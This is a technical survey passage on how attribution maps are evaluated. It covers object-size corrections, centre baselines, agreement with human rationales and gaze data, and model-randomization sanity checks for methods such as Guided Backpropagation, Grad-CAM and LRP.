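Kohlbrenner and colleagues propose a correction for size. Writing μ for mass accuracy, S_in for the area of the box and S_tot for the area of the picture, they define the weighted score as

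μ_w = μ × S_tot / S_in

S_in/S_tot is *p*, so the corrected score is μ/*p*. A uniform map has μ = *p* and therefore scores 1 whatever the object's size, as it should after a correction for chance.

The correction changes how the methods rank. On ImageNet, guided backpropagation fell from second of nine by mass accuracy to sixth by the weighted score, while one variant of LRP rose from sixth to second.

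The weighted score has a maximum of 1/*p*, where *p* is the fraction of the picture the object fills. The maximum is 2 for an object that fills half the picture and 200 for one that fills 0.5%. In a dataset with 99 objects of the first size and one of the second, a perfect map for the small object would add more to the total (200) than perfect maps for the other 99 combined (198). Luck also affects the score more when the object is small. A map with all its attribution on one random pixel would usually score 0 on the small object, but one time in 200 it would score 200.

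Small boxes raise the published averages of the weighted score. On ImageNet, the best composite LRP had a mass accuracy of 0.714, 1.3 times the uniform map's 0.547, yet its average weighted score was 1.9. Kohlbrenner and colleagues intended to emphasize small objects because they are harder to locate. But 1/*p* is a very steep weighting, and wanting a chance level of 1 does not justify counting a tiny object a hundred times as heavily as a large one.

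### Rescaling between chance and perfect

Another correction measures how far a score has moved from chance towards perfection:

(score − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

This rescaled score is 0 for a uniform map and 1 for a map with perfect mass accuracy, so small objects can no longer dominate through a higher maximum. Large objects can dominate instead. If an object fills 90% of the picture, rescaling turns a difference of 0.02 in mass accuracy into 0.2. A map that misses such an object completely scores −9, while one that misses an object filling 5% of the picture scores −0.05.

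The next table shows the diffuse and sharp methods with both corrections applied. The diffuse method scores better than the sharp one when the share of large objects exceeds the value in the last column.

| Score | Diffuse, large | Diffuse, small | Sharp, large | Sharp, small | Diffuse wins above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass accuracy | 1 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 60% |
| Divided by *p* | 2 | 5 | 1.4 | 14 | 94% |
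| Rescaled | 1 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 44% |

The corrections move the threshold in opposite directions. If half the objects are large, the sharp method scores higher on mass accuracy (0.70 to 0.63) and on the divided score (7.7 to 3.5), but the diffuse method scores higher on the rescaled score (0.61 to 0.54). Both corrections set the chance level properly for each object, but they rank the two methods differently because they weight large and small objects differently in the average.

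*Attention IoU* (2025) uses "size invariance" for a different property. It argues that a score should stay constant when the map and the mask grow or shrink together, because attributes such as hair and eye colour cover very different areas of a picture. Mass accuracy already has this property, but the property does not remove the distortion, which comes from maps that do not shrink with the object, such as a uniform map or a patch of fixed size.

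### Size bands and several objects

Reporting results separately for each range of object sizes avoids choosing a weighting. In the example, it would show that the diffuse method is better on large objects and the sharp one on small objects, which is more useful than any average. Some tests get a similar benefit by building pictures from equal-sized grid cells.

Scores within a size band still need to be compared with a chance level, because object sizes vary within the band. For boxes that fill up to 25% of the picture, the uniform map averaged 0.128 on ImageNet and 0.100 on VOC. Pictures of small objects also contain more background. If the model uses some of it, a faithful map should have a lower mass accuracy, so a lower score for small objects does not always indicate a flaw in the method.

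The difficult subset of the pointing game contains only images where the target class falls within a single size band and another class is present. The second condition is useful because a method that highlights every object regardless of class will often point to the wrong one. But the subset doesn't remove the effect of position. Pointing at the centre still scores 42.4% on VOC, although a random point would hit objects of this size only about 10% of the time, before allowing for the tolerance.

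Size can also distort the score within a single picture. In *Towards Size-invariant Salient Object Detection*, Bao, Xu and colleagues (2025) study a related task, where a model outlines the objects that stand out in a picture. They show that common scores are sums over regions weighted by area, so missing a small object has little effect on the score if the model finds a large one. They propose scoring each object separately and then averaging.

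The same thing can happen with attribution maps. If a near cow fills 19% of the picture and a distant one fills 1%, a map that evenly covers only the near cow has a mass accuracy of 1 and an IoU of 0.95. However, the remedy is harder to justify here than in object detection, where the task is to find every object. A classifier may need only the near cow to predict "cow", and in that case a map that leaves out the distant one is correct.

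### Comparing with the centre

Including a centre baseline is the simplest way to reveal the effect of position, and it takes almost no extra work. It also provides a better chance level for the pointing game than *p* does. Grad-CAM's 86.6% on the full VOC test set closes 56% of the gap between the centre baseline and a perfect score, and its 74.0% on the difficult subset closes 55%. Its score is 12.6 points lower on the difficult subset, but its relative advantage over the baseline is about the same. DeConvNet closes 3% of the gap on the difficult subset and scores below the baseline on the full set.

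Other scores, such as mass accuracy and IoU, need a different baseline because a single central pixel is not a fair comparison for them. A central patch about as large as the highlighted area in the method's own maps would be fairer. It would show how much of the score a method could get from position and spread alone, but the result would depend on the patch's size and shape, so researchers would have to report both.

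A method can also get the same score as always pointing at the centre of the image while hitting objects in different images. Counting its hits on objects that do not cover the centre would distinguish it from a method that mostly points at the centre.

The centre baseline does not use the picture's contents, so comparing a method with it cannot show whether the method depends on the model or only on the picture. The edge map of Kuturin and colleagues, for example, depended only on the picture.

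## Agreement with human attention and human-marked reasons

An object mask shows where a cow is in a picture, but not which details make a person call it a cow. Researchers compare maps with human reasoning using words people marked as reasons, parts of a picture people looked at or clicked on, or people's ratings of the maps.

### Words marked as reasons

A human rationale is the part of an input that a person marks as the reason for a label. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combines seven text datasets that include such rationales into one benchmark. The tasks include judging whether a film review is positive, checking a claim against Wikipedia and working out what a medical trial found. Annotators marked words or phrases in some datasets and whole sentences in others.

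The benchmark has three scores for agreement:

- Token F1 combines precision *P*, the share of the map's highlighted words that the person marked, with recall *R*, the share of the person's words that the map highlights. The score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).
- IOU F1 counts a match if the intersection over union of the two selections is above 0.5. The score is the F1 of these matches.
- AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, needs no cut-off. It is high when the map ranks the marked words above the others.

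Suppose the input is the review "The plot is thin but the acting is simply wonderful". One annotator marks only "wonderful", and another marks "the acting is simply wonderful". A map that highlights "simply wonderful" has a token F1 of 0.67 against the first annotator and 0.57 against the second. The annotators score only 0.33 against each other, although they probably have the same reason in mind and differ only in how much of the phrase they mark.

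Annotation rules also affect the scores. In the e-SNLI dataset, annotators marked the words that show whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When the answer was "neither", they could mark words only in the second sentence, so a map that highlights the first sentence loses points even if the model relied on it. In other datasets, annotators marked enough evidence to justify the label but not all the evidence, so a map gets no credit for highlighting good evidence they skipped. DeYoung and colleagues collected exhaustive annotations for some of the test data to reduce this problem.

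DeYoung and colleagues treat agreement as a measure of plausibility only, and they add separate deletion-based scores for faithfulness.

### Sharpening, clicking and looking

For pictures, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, asked people to sharpen the parts of a blurred image that they needed to answer a question about it. They tried three versions of the task and kept one in which people already knew the answer and had to sharpen as little as possible. A second group, who saw only the partly sharpened pictures, answered 78.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 80.0% for the original pictures. The sharpened regions were therefore nearly sufficient for a person to answer the questions, though other regions might also have been sufficient.

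Clicks come from two online games. *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017) introduced Clicktionary, and *Learning what and where to attend* (2018) describes its larger successor, ClickMe. In both, one player uncovers parts of a picture and a partner tries to name the object as quickly as possible. The partner is a person in Clicktionary but the VGG-16 network in ClickMe (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022, *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*). Clicks therefore record what a player thinks will help the partner. ClickMe covers 196,499 pictures and Clicktionary 200, but ClickMe's players may have learned what works for VGG-16.

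Eye tracking records where people look, whether or not they use what they see there. The Clicktionary paper found that its click maps had at best a weak association with maps of what draws people's gaze. Das and colleagues compared their sharpened regions with the output of a model that predicts where people look when they view a picture freely, with no question to answer. The average rank correlation was 0.50, but much of it came from a shared preference for the centre. When they kept only the human maps that did not correlate positively with a central blob, the correlation fell to −0.06.

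*A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) lists eye movements among the references researchers use to judge plausibility for text. But a reader's eyes may rest on a rare or confusing word that has no bearing on whether a review is positive. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) collected rationales for 263 film-review sentences that already had eye-tracking data, so that researchers could compare gaze and justification directly.

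### Ratings of maps

Ratings record people's opinions, so their meaning depends on the question asked. *Grad-CAM* (2016) showed 54 online workers maps from two networks, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, for pictures that both had classified correctly. The workers judged which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2, with positive scores favouring VGG-16. The average score was 1.00 with maps from guided backpropagation and 1.27 with maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines that method with Grad-CAM.

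This design tests the attribution methods against a known difference between two models, which is better than asking whether a map looks right. But it involved only one pair of networks, and VGG-16's higher overall accuracy doesn't mean it had better reasons for its answers on these pictures. A method that made VGG-16's maps look neater would also have done well. A shorter paper from the same year, also called *Grad-CAM* (2016), reports a separate faithfulness score alongside the ratings and acknowledges that a more faithful map could be "completely opaque to human inspection".

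*Grad-CAM++* (2017) asked 13 people which of two maps best described the object in each of 250 pictures. Grad-CAM++ scored 109.69 and Grad-CAM scored 56.08, and people judged the two about equal in the remaining third of cases. The paper presents this as evidence that its maps inspire more trust in the model. But people could answer by comparing each map with the object, so the result is closer to a localization score judged by eye.

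The question people are asked can also change which explanation they rate highest. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024) gives separate scores for different rating questions. On one image dataset, the explanation that scored highest on two of the questions came second on a third.

The way software draws a map may also affect how people judge it. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) studies how people judge whether a map aligns with an object. It argues that when the alignment is ambiguous, judgements should vary with the visual design, so a score computed from the map's values alone may no longer match people's judgements.

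### How far people agree with each other

If two people mark different reasons for the same label, no map can match both perfectly. The table gives the agreement that DeYoung and colleagues report for six of their datasets. Cohen's kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Dataset | Task | Kappa | Token F1 | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | yes/no questions about a passage | 0.62 | 0.62 | 199 |
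| CoS-E | common-sense questions | 0.62 | 0.65 | 100 |
| Movie Reviews | positive or negative review | 0.71 | 0.80 | 96 |
| MultiRC | reading comprehension | 0.73 | 0.75 | 99 |
| e-SNLI | relation between two sentences | 0.74 | 0.80 | 9,807 |
| FEVER | checking claims | 0.85 | 0.87 | 24 |

This is substantial agreement, though some of the figures are probably too high because of how they were calculated. For BoolQ, Movie Reviews and e-SNLI, the researchers compared each annotator with a majority that included that annotator. For the other three datasets, members of the research team marked a sample and compared their marks with the existing rationales.

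Jakobsen and colleagues examined whether disagreement varies with demographics. They analysed 744 people in six equal groups, defined by two age ranges and three ethnicities (Black, Latino and White). Participants chose their own label for each text before marking their reasons, whereas most datasets ask people to justify a label they were given. The researchers compared rationales only for texts where all six groups had chosen the same label. White annotators' rationales were on average the most similar to other people's. Young Black annotators' rationales were less similar, especially on the two sentiment datasets.

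The researchers also compared the rationales with attribution maps for 16 language models. They produced the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and attention rollout, which combines a model's attention weights across its layers. On the sentiment datasets, the LRP maps matched older annotators' rationales better than younger annotators' within each ethnic group, except among White annotators on one dataset. On the common-sense dataset, the groups differed little.

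The gap in token F1 between the best-matched and worst-matched groups was 0.054 for the average model. Some of this gap may be due to chance, because each group supplied only one annotation per text and six groups will always differ a little. The results from the 16 models also don't independently confirm the gap, since the researchers compared all the models with the same annotations.

Agreement was low. People marked about 30% of the words, and the researchers highlighted a similar share in each map. The LRP maps had an average token F1 of 0.29, about the same as a random selection of that size would have (roughly 0.3). But the overlap reached one half in 24% of cases, which random selections would rarely do. The maps therefore seem to have matched people well on some texts and worse than chance on others.

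### Whether human reasons are enough for a model

Even if everyone agreed on the reasons, a model might need different words. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, tested this by applying faithfulness measures to rationales from people. Let *p* be the model's probability for the label that it predicts from the full text. They define

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, *p*(full text) − *p*(rationale only))

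comprehensiveness = max(0, *p*(full text) − *p*(text without the rationale))

Sufficiency is high if the words people marked are enough on their own to preserve the prediction, and comprehensiveness is high if removing those words weakens it. Carton and colleagues used six datasets and four kinds of model, from logistic regression to RoBERTa, a large pretrained language model. RoBERTa was the most accurate, but the marked words were less sufficient for it than for logistic regression or random forests on five of the six datasets. Their comprehensiveness for RoBERTa was between 0.3 and 0.5.

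Some failures occurred because annotators marked too little of the relevant text. One claim was that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The annotator marked the release date but not the album's title, so the rationale had a sufficiency of 0.005. In another case, an annotator marked only one of two personal attacks in a comment. Removing the marked attack barely changed the prediction because the other one remained.

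Other failures came from the measure. If a model predicts "no attack" even for an empty text, an empty rationale counts as perfectly sufficient for that label. Carton and colleagues correct for this by calculating (*S* − *S*₀)/(1 − *S*₀), where *S* is the rationale's sufficiency and *S*₀ is the sufficiency of an empty text. After the correction, human rationales for "no attack" were barely more informative than an empty text.

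A text reduced to a few marked words is also unlike the model's training data. A RoBERTa model trained only on rationales was more accurate on them than the original model on four of the six datasets. This suggests that some of the original model's difficulty came from the unfamiliar format rather than missing information.

These results are a problem for treating human rationales as the correct answer, because where a rationale is insufficient for the model, a map that matches it perfectly will also score badly on sufficiency. Carton and colleagues conclude that researchers should not treat human rationales simply as a gold standard.

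### Comparing models and comparing methods

An agreement score depends both on whether the model reasons like people and on whether the attribution method accurately shows what the model uses. The cow image shows how the two can be confused when we compare the model that uses the grass with one that uses the four pixels of the cow. One attribution method is faithful to both models, while another ignores the model and always highlights the cow. If people mark the cow as the reason, the agreement scores are as follows.

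| Model | Faithful method | Tracing method |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the cow | 1 | 1 |
| Uses the grass | 0 | 1 |

The faithful method correctly shows that only one of the models reasons like people, but the tracing method gives both models the same score. The two methods score the same on the cow model, but the tracing method scores higher on the grass model, even though its map is wrong.

To find out which model reasons more like people, a researcher should use the same attribution method and human data for every model, and the method has to be about equally faithful to all of them. To find out which method is better, the researcher should hold the model fixed and have independent evidence that it uses the same reasons as people. The researcher can't answer either question by changing the model and the method together.

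### Accurate models and human-like maps

Fel and colleagues used a single attribution method, gradient maps, to compare 84 image networks. For each ImageNet photograph, they measured the rank correlation between a network's gradient map and the average ClickMe map. They divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between the average maps of two random halves of the participants, so a score of 100% means that a network agrees with people as well as the two halves agree with each other.

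DenseNet121 had the highest agreement, at only 38%. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt had the highest accuracy (85.8%) but an agreement of 22%, the same as BagNet33, which was only 63% accurate. Only 42 of the 84 networks did better than a control that used the average ClickMe map for every picture, so position explains much of the agreement.

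The newer networks may rely on different parts of the picture from people, but the gradient method may also describe some networks less accurately than others. For example, the checkerboard patterns that Muzellec and colleagues found in gradient maps could lower a network's score even if it used the same parts of the picture as people.

Fel and colleagues also ran an experiment that used no attribution maps from the networks. They showed 199 people pictures in which noise covered everything except some of the pixels that Clicktionary players considered important. The participants had 550 milliseconds to decide whether each picture contained an animal. The networks did the same task, and the researchers compared how quickly accuracy rose for people and networks as more of the important pixels became visible. Here too, the more accurate networks were generally less like people, and BagNet33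 was the most human-like.

This is stronger evidence that the networks themselves differ from people, though it comes from a single task with 200 unusual-looking pictures. Fel and colleagues suggest that the more accurate networks may exploit shortcuts in ImageNet or have become better than people at the task.

They then trained networks to classify pictures and match the ClickMe maps. For ViT, a transformer-based image network, agreement on new pictures rose from 28.7% to 72.6% and accuracy also improved. *Learning what and where to attend* had reported a similar result for a ResNet-50 network with an added attention module. Training on ClickMe maps raised that network's agreement score from 64 to 89 out of 100 and lowered its classification error from 53.9% to 49.3%.

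Higher agreement is expected when the training objective includes it. However, the retrained ViT also became more like people in the animal experiment, which was not part of its training. This suggests the training changed how the network recognized objects as well as how its gradient maps looked.

The later *Sparks of Explainability* links human-like explanations to robustness, especially in 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than the input does. This constraint affects what a network learns, but it also limits the size of its gradients. Some of the closer match to human explanations could therefore come from cleaner maps rather than more human-like reasoning.

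Whether larger language models agree more with human rationales can depend on the attribution method. Jakobsen and colleagues found that larger models generally predicted labels better, but their attention rollout maps agreed less with human rationales on all three datasets. With LRP, larger models agreed significantly less on one of the sentiment datasets but significantly more on the common-sense dataset. The models, texts and annotations were the same for both methods, so the choice of method alone reversed the conclusion about model size on the common-sense dataset.

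### Comparing methods on language models

Zaman and Belinkov held the models fixed and compared eight attribution methods on a task similar to e-SNLI. To test faithfulness without deleting words, they gave a multilingual model the same sentence in English and in another language, then checked whether the map highlighted corresponding words. The methods that did best on this test were not the ones that agreed most with human highlights.

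A weakness of the translation test is that a map can be consistent across languages without explaining the prediction. The best method, the gradient multiplied by the input, had an average correlation of 0.72. The second-best, at 0.70, reads off the activations of one layer without using the model's output.

*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) presents a software tool that scores eight attribution methods for plausibility, faithfulness and complexity. It uses the three agreement scores from ERASER. In the paper's demonstration on film reviews with one language model, SHAP scored best on all three. But the differences were small, with a token F1 of 0.316 for SHAP and between 0.293 and 0.297 for the other seven methods.

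The table compares four of the methods. Soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency partly suppress words instead of deleting them. FAD and AUC-TP measure how the model performs as the tool removes the highest-scoring words. Higher is better in the first two columns and lower is better in the rest.

| Method | Token F1 | Soft comprehensiveness | Soft sufficiency | AUC-TP | FAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
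| SHAP | 0.316 | 0.118 | 0.047 | 0.515 | 0.947 |
| Gradient | 0.295 | 0.251 | 0.001 | 0.501 | 0.956 |
| LIME | 0.294 | 0.089 | 0.002 | 0.488 | 0.920 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.295 | 0.095 | 0.018 | 0.510 | 0.882 |

SHAP, the method that agreed best with people, ranked fourth, seventh, last and seventh among the eight methods on the four faithfulness measures, in column order. The measures also rank the methods differently from one another. Dhaini and colleagues name DeepLIFT as the most faithful method, particularly on the soft measures, but in their results the gradient method ranks first on both soft measures and DeepLIFT leads only on FAD.

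The tool can also have a language model describe the maps and scores, and the description could influence anyone who rates them. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, asked people to rate the plausibility of answers to common-sense questions on a five-point scale. When people also saw an argument against the answer, written by GPT-4o, the average rating fell by 0.94 points on one dataset and 0.76 on the other. The study did not involve attribution maps, but it suggests that text shown with a map may strongly affect how people rate the map.

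EvalxNLP covers only classification. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, also covers models that generate text and often write out their reasoning. Like EvalxNLP, it assesses methods by plausibility and faithfulness.

### The question that a map answers

A map and a human rationale can also disagree because they are answers to different questions. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) classifies these questions along two axes, reference frame and granularity. The reference frame is pointwise for "Why husky?" and contrastive for "Why husky and not shih-tzu?". Granularity is the level of the category, such as the class "husky" or the group "dog".

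The correct map can change with the classes being compared. Fur texture may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the model classified the animal as a dog rather than a cat. If annotators mark everything that makes the animal a dog, their rationale is a poor standard for a map that explains why the model predicted "husky" rather than "shih-tzu". For a fair comparison, annotators would need to mark what distinguishes a husky from a shih-tzu.

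Elisha and colleagues do not collect human data of this kind. They propose four faithfulness measures for contrastive and group-level questions, all based on blacking out the highest-scoring pixels in steps. One of them applies to a map that shows why the model might prefer class B over class A, where A is the class it actually predicted. It averages

*f*_A(edited image) − *f*_B(edited image)

over the steps, where *f*_A and *f*_B are the model's probabilities for the two classes. Removing the evidence for B should leave A well ahead. But A was ahead to begin with, so a map that highlights irrelevant background could also score well.

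They tested ten attribution methods, five on convolutional networks and five on transformers, and adapted them to each question where necessary. On the convolutional networks, the ranking was almost the same for all four measures, so the choice of question made little difference to which method scored best. Iterated Integrated Attributions, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, came first, followed by Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, then SHAP, then Integrated Gradients.

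## Maps that look right but do not depend on the model

The tracing method in the previous section highlights the cow whichever pixels the model uses, so its maps agree perfectly with people's reasons but explain nothing about the model. A researcher can detect such a method by changing the model and checking whether the map changes. The cow model has sixteen weights, 0.25 for each pixel in the bottom row and zero elsewhere. If the researcher replaces them with random numbers, the gradient map becomes those numbers, while the tracing method still highlights the cow.

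### The randomization test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into two tests for neural networks. The first destroys the learned weights in stages:

1. Make a map for a picture with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and make the map again.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain.
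4. Compare each new map with the original.

They also randomized single layers while leaving the rest intact.

In the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it had memorized them. It gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map of a CT scan looks the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map cannot explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

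They used four measures of similarity. Two were Spearman rank correlations, one with the signs of the scores and one without, which compare how two maps rank the pixels. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows. The fourth, HOG, correlates the directions of local edges. As a check, they compared gradient, gradient-times-input and Integrated Gradients maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and every average similarity was within 0.005 of zero.

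### Which maps changed

The networks were Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and smaller ones that classified handwritten digits or items of clothing. The table summarizes the results.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | map changes | map changes |
| Grad-CAM | map changes | map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | signs change, visible structure remains | signs change, visible structure remains |
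| Guided Backpropagation | almost no change | some change, but the map still highlights the digit |

Guided Grad-CAM's maps also hardly changed when the weights were randomized. In another experiment, Guided Backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps for a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays and for a network with completely random weights.

For Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation of signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the correlation of absolute scores stayed high, and a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture. The picture remains visible because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values, a problem Smilkov and colleagues had warned about. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrated this by multiplying a picture by random numbers instead of gradients, which left its structure visible.

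Grad-CAM's result is also less clear than it looks in the table. The paper lists it among the methods that pass, but its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals, measured by SSIM, as those of Guided Backpropagation.

### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness and needs no training or model. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with attribution maps for the same photographs and found a striking resemblance. Guided Backpropagation and its variants produced the maps most like the edge detector's, and they were also the methods least sensitive to randomization.

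They warn of confirmation bias. A viewer who knows that the network predicted "bird" sees the bird's outline and assumes it explains the prediction. Localization scores have a similar weakness, as Kuturin and colleagues found with their edge map.

Edges can appear in a map without any learning, as in a very small network that slides one 3×3 filter over a greyscale image, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. Nine filter positions cover each pixel, and the pixel's gradient is the sum of the weights applied to it at the positions where the response is positive. In a patch of even brightness, all nine responses are the same, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, some responses are positive and others are not, so the pixels there stand out, even if the filter weights are random.

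### How Guided Backpropagation rebuilds the picture

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), which applied DeConvNet to image classifiers, states that DeConvNet's output should resemble pieces of the input. It argues that because the network has learned to tell classes apart, these pieces show which parts of the image matter for classification. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) gives reasons to doubt that the pieces show what matters for classification.

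The methods differ in how they send a signal back through a ReLU, a unit that passes on positive values and turns negative ones into zero:

- The gradient method passes the signal back if the unit was active for this picture.
- DeConvNet passes it back if the signal itself is positive.
- Guided Backpropagation requires both.

Consider a network with one layer of *N* random filters, followed by the class scores. Let *y* be a small patch of the picture, *wᵢ* the weights of filter *i*, and *Vᵢ* the weight that connects this filter's response to the class score. For this patch, Guided Backpropagation calculates

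(1/*N*) Σᵢ max(*Vᵢ*, 0) × *wᵢ*, summed over the filters with *wᵢ* · *y* > 0

Every filter in the sum responds positively to the patch, so each one points partly in the direction of *y*. Their other components are random and cancel out when *N* is large. The sum is then a scaled copy of the patch, and combining the copies rebuilds the picture. The class makes no difference because the positive parts of the random *Vᵢ* have the same average for every class.

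The plain gradient uses *Vᵢ* instead of max(*Vᵢ*, 0), so positive and negative terms cancel, leaving noise. DeConvNet also produces noise in this network because it includes filters that did not respond to the patch. In networks with max-pooling, however, DeConvNet behaves like Guided Backpropagation because max-pooling mostly selects active units.

Small filters make the copying easy. For 3×3 filters on a colour picture, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough to keep the error below 0.1. In a network where every unit is connected to the whole picture, 70,000 units gave a worse copy than 64 filters in a convolutional network.

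In a VGG-16 network with random weights, Guided Backpropagation reproduced every fine detail of the input image, but in the trained network it left out much of the background, because the trained filters do not respond to patches without edges or other learned patterns. The map therefore depends on the learned weights of the convolutional layers, so it is too strong to call the method independent of the model.

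Maps from Guided Backpropagation and DeConvNet hardly depend on the network's decision. On 10,000 ImageNet pictures, Nie and colleagues made maps for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between them. The distance was much larger for the gradient method than for the other two. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the other two stayed almost the same.

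### Why a partial copy scores well

An attribution map that partly copies the photograph has much of what people look for. Its continuous lines look more coherent than speckle, although thin outlines don't score well on every measure of coherence. Plain backgrounds have few edges, so the highlights often fall on the object. People can also recognize what the map shows, which makes them more likely to approve of it.

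Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM both failed the randomization test, which changes how to read some results from earlier sections. Guided Backpropagation did well on mass accuracy in Kohlbrenner and colleagues' ImageNet comparison. In the *Grad-CAM* rating study, which predates the test, people judged VGG-16 more reliable than AlexNet from maps made with these two methods. Because the two networks have different filters, their maps copy the image with different quality. This difference could have influenced the ratings even if the maps showed nothing about the reasons for the networks' predictions.

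### Objection: the result depends on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept that a useful map must depend on the model, but argue that the original experiments did not show that Guided Backpropagation lacks this dependence. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so a random network may respond mainly to the digit, as the trained network should. A faithful method could therefore give similar maps for both. ImageNet photographs with one central object may have the same problem.

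They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore something that a random one would respond to. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. In another, each picture combined two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first determined the label. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy.

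On these tasks, the gradient method and Guided Backpropagation both passed. In the examples shown, their maps highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for a random network. This fits Nie and colleagues' account, since a network that has learned to ignore baboons may filter them out before the copy forms. The evidence is example maps rather than similarity scores, but it is enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation always ignores what a network has learned.

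*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests on image and text data and reported that the outcome also varies with how researchers randomize the weights.

### Objection: noise passes and some structure should survive

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network*, started from a contradiction between two kinds of test. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) changed less under randomization than those from the gradient method, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. But they did much better on a deletion test, which replaced high-scoring patches in 1,000 ImageNet pictures with blurred ones. Several members of the team had helped to develop LRP, and deleting whole patches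 may favour smoother maps, but their two explanations for the contradiction do not depend on the deletion test.

The first concerns the similarity measure. For windows *A* and *B* at the same position in two maps, SSIM multiplies a term for brightness by

(2σ_AB + *C*) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + *C*)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances, σ_AB is the covariance and *C* is a small constant. If the two maps are unrelated noise, σ_AB is about zero and so is the score. Since a low similarity counts as a good result, a method that returned new noise every time would do nearly as well as possible. Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, which gives gradient-based methods an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

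The second explanation is that randomizing from the top down preserves much of the network's behaviour. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, random weights above them cannot make it affect the output, so a faithful map should give it a low score both before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed a random layer, and every activation in the first group is at least ten times as large as any in the second. Binder and colleagues prove that when the first group's contribution is positive, the second group's has at most about a 3% chance of exceeding it.

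Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a copy of the signal around a layer. When the team randomized one layer of ResNet-34, the LRP maps barely changed. This was the right result, because the network's scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the originals.

They conclude that researchers should use the test only to check whether randomization affects a map, not to rank the methods that pass.

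### Revised tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) propose two replacements for the model parameter randomization test (MPRT). One, Smooth MPRT, averages the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture before comparing them, which removes much of the advantage of noisy methods. It also randomizes from the bottom layer upwards, so that learned features do not survive beneath the random layers. With this averaging, the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Randomization now appeared to change the maps of gradient-based methods much less, while Guided Backpropagation's result hardly changed.

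Efficient MPRT does not compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's scores into bins and calculates the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, then measures how much the entropy rises when all the weights become random:

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

This version of the test is based on the idea that a random network contains less information, so a faithful map of it should be more disordered. It ranked Guided Backpropagation above the gradient method and SmoothGrad, reversing the original result. It also gave random maps lower scores than the original test did, though not always the lowest.

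However, the histogram does not record where the scores are. If new weights made the cow model use the four cow pixels instead of the bottom row, the faithful map would highlight four different pixels but still consist of four equal scores and twelve zeros. Its entropy would stay the same, so Efficient MPRT would give it a score of zero.

Hedström and colleagues also checked whether the results of all three versions of the test stayed stable under slight disturbances and changed under severe ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the three versions scored between 0.52 and 0.74. Each new version scored higher than the original in 12 of 16 comparisons, often by less than the margin of error. The maps from every attribution method they examined, including Guided Backpropagation, changed to some degree under randomization, so every method passed the yes-or-no test.

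Papers from 2026 still use different measures and reach results that depend on them:

- *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compares maps of a medical image classifier before and after full randomization. For its own method, the cosine similarity was 0.963, which suggests almost no change. But the top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative scores.
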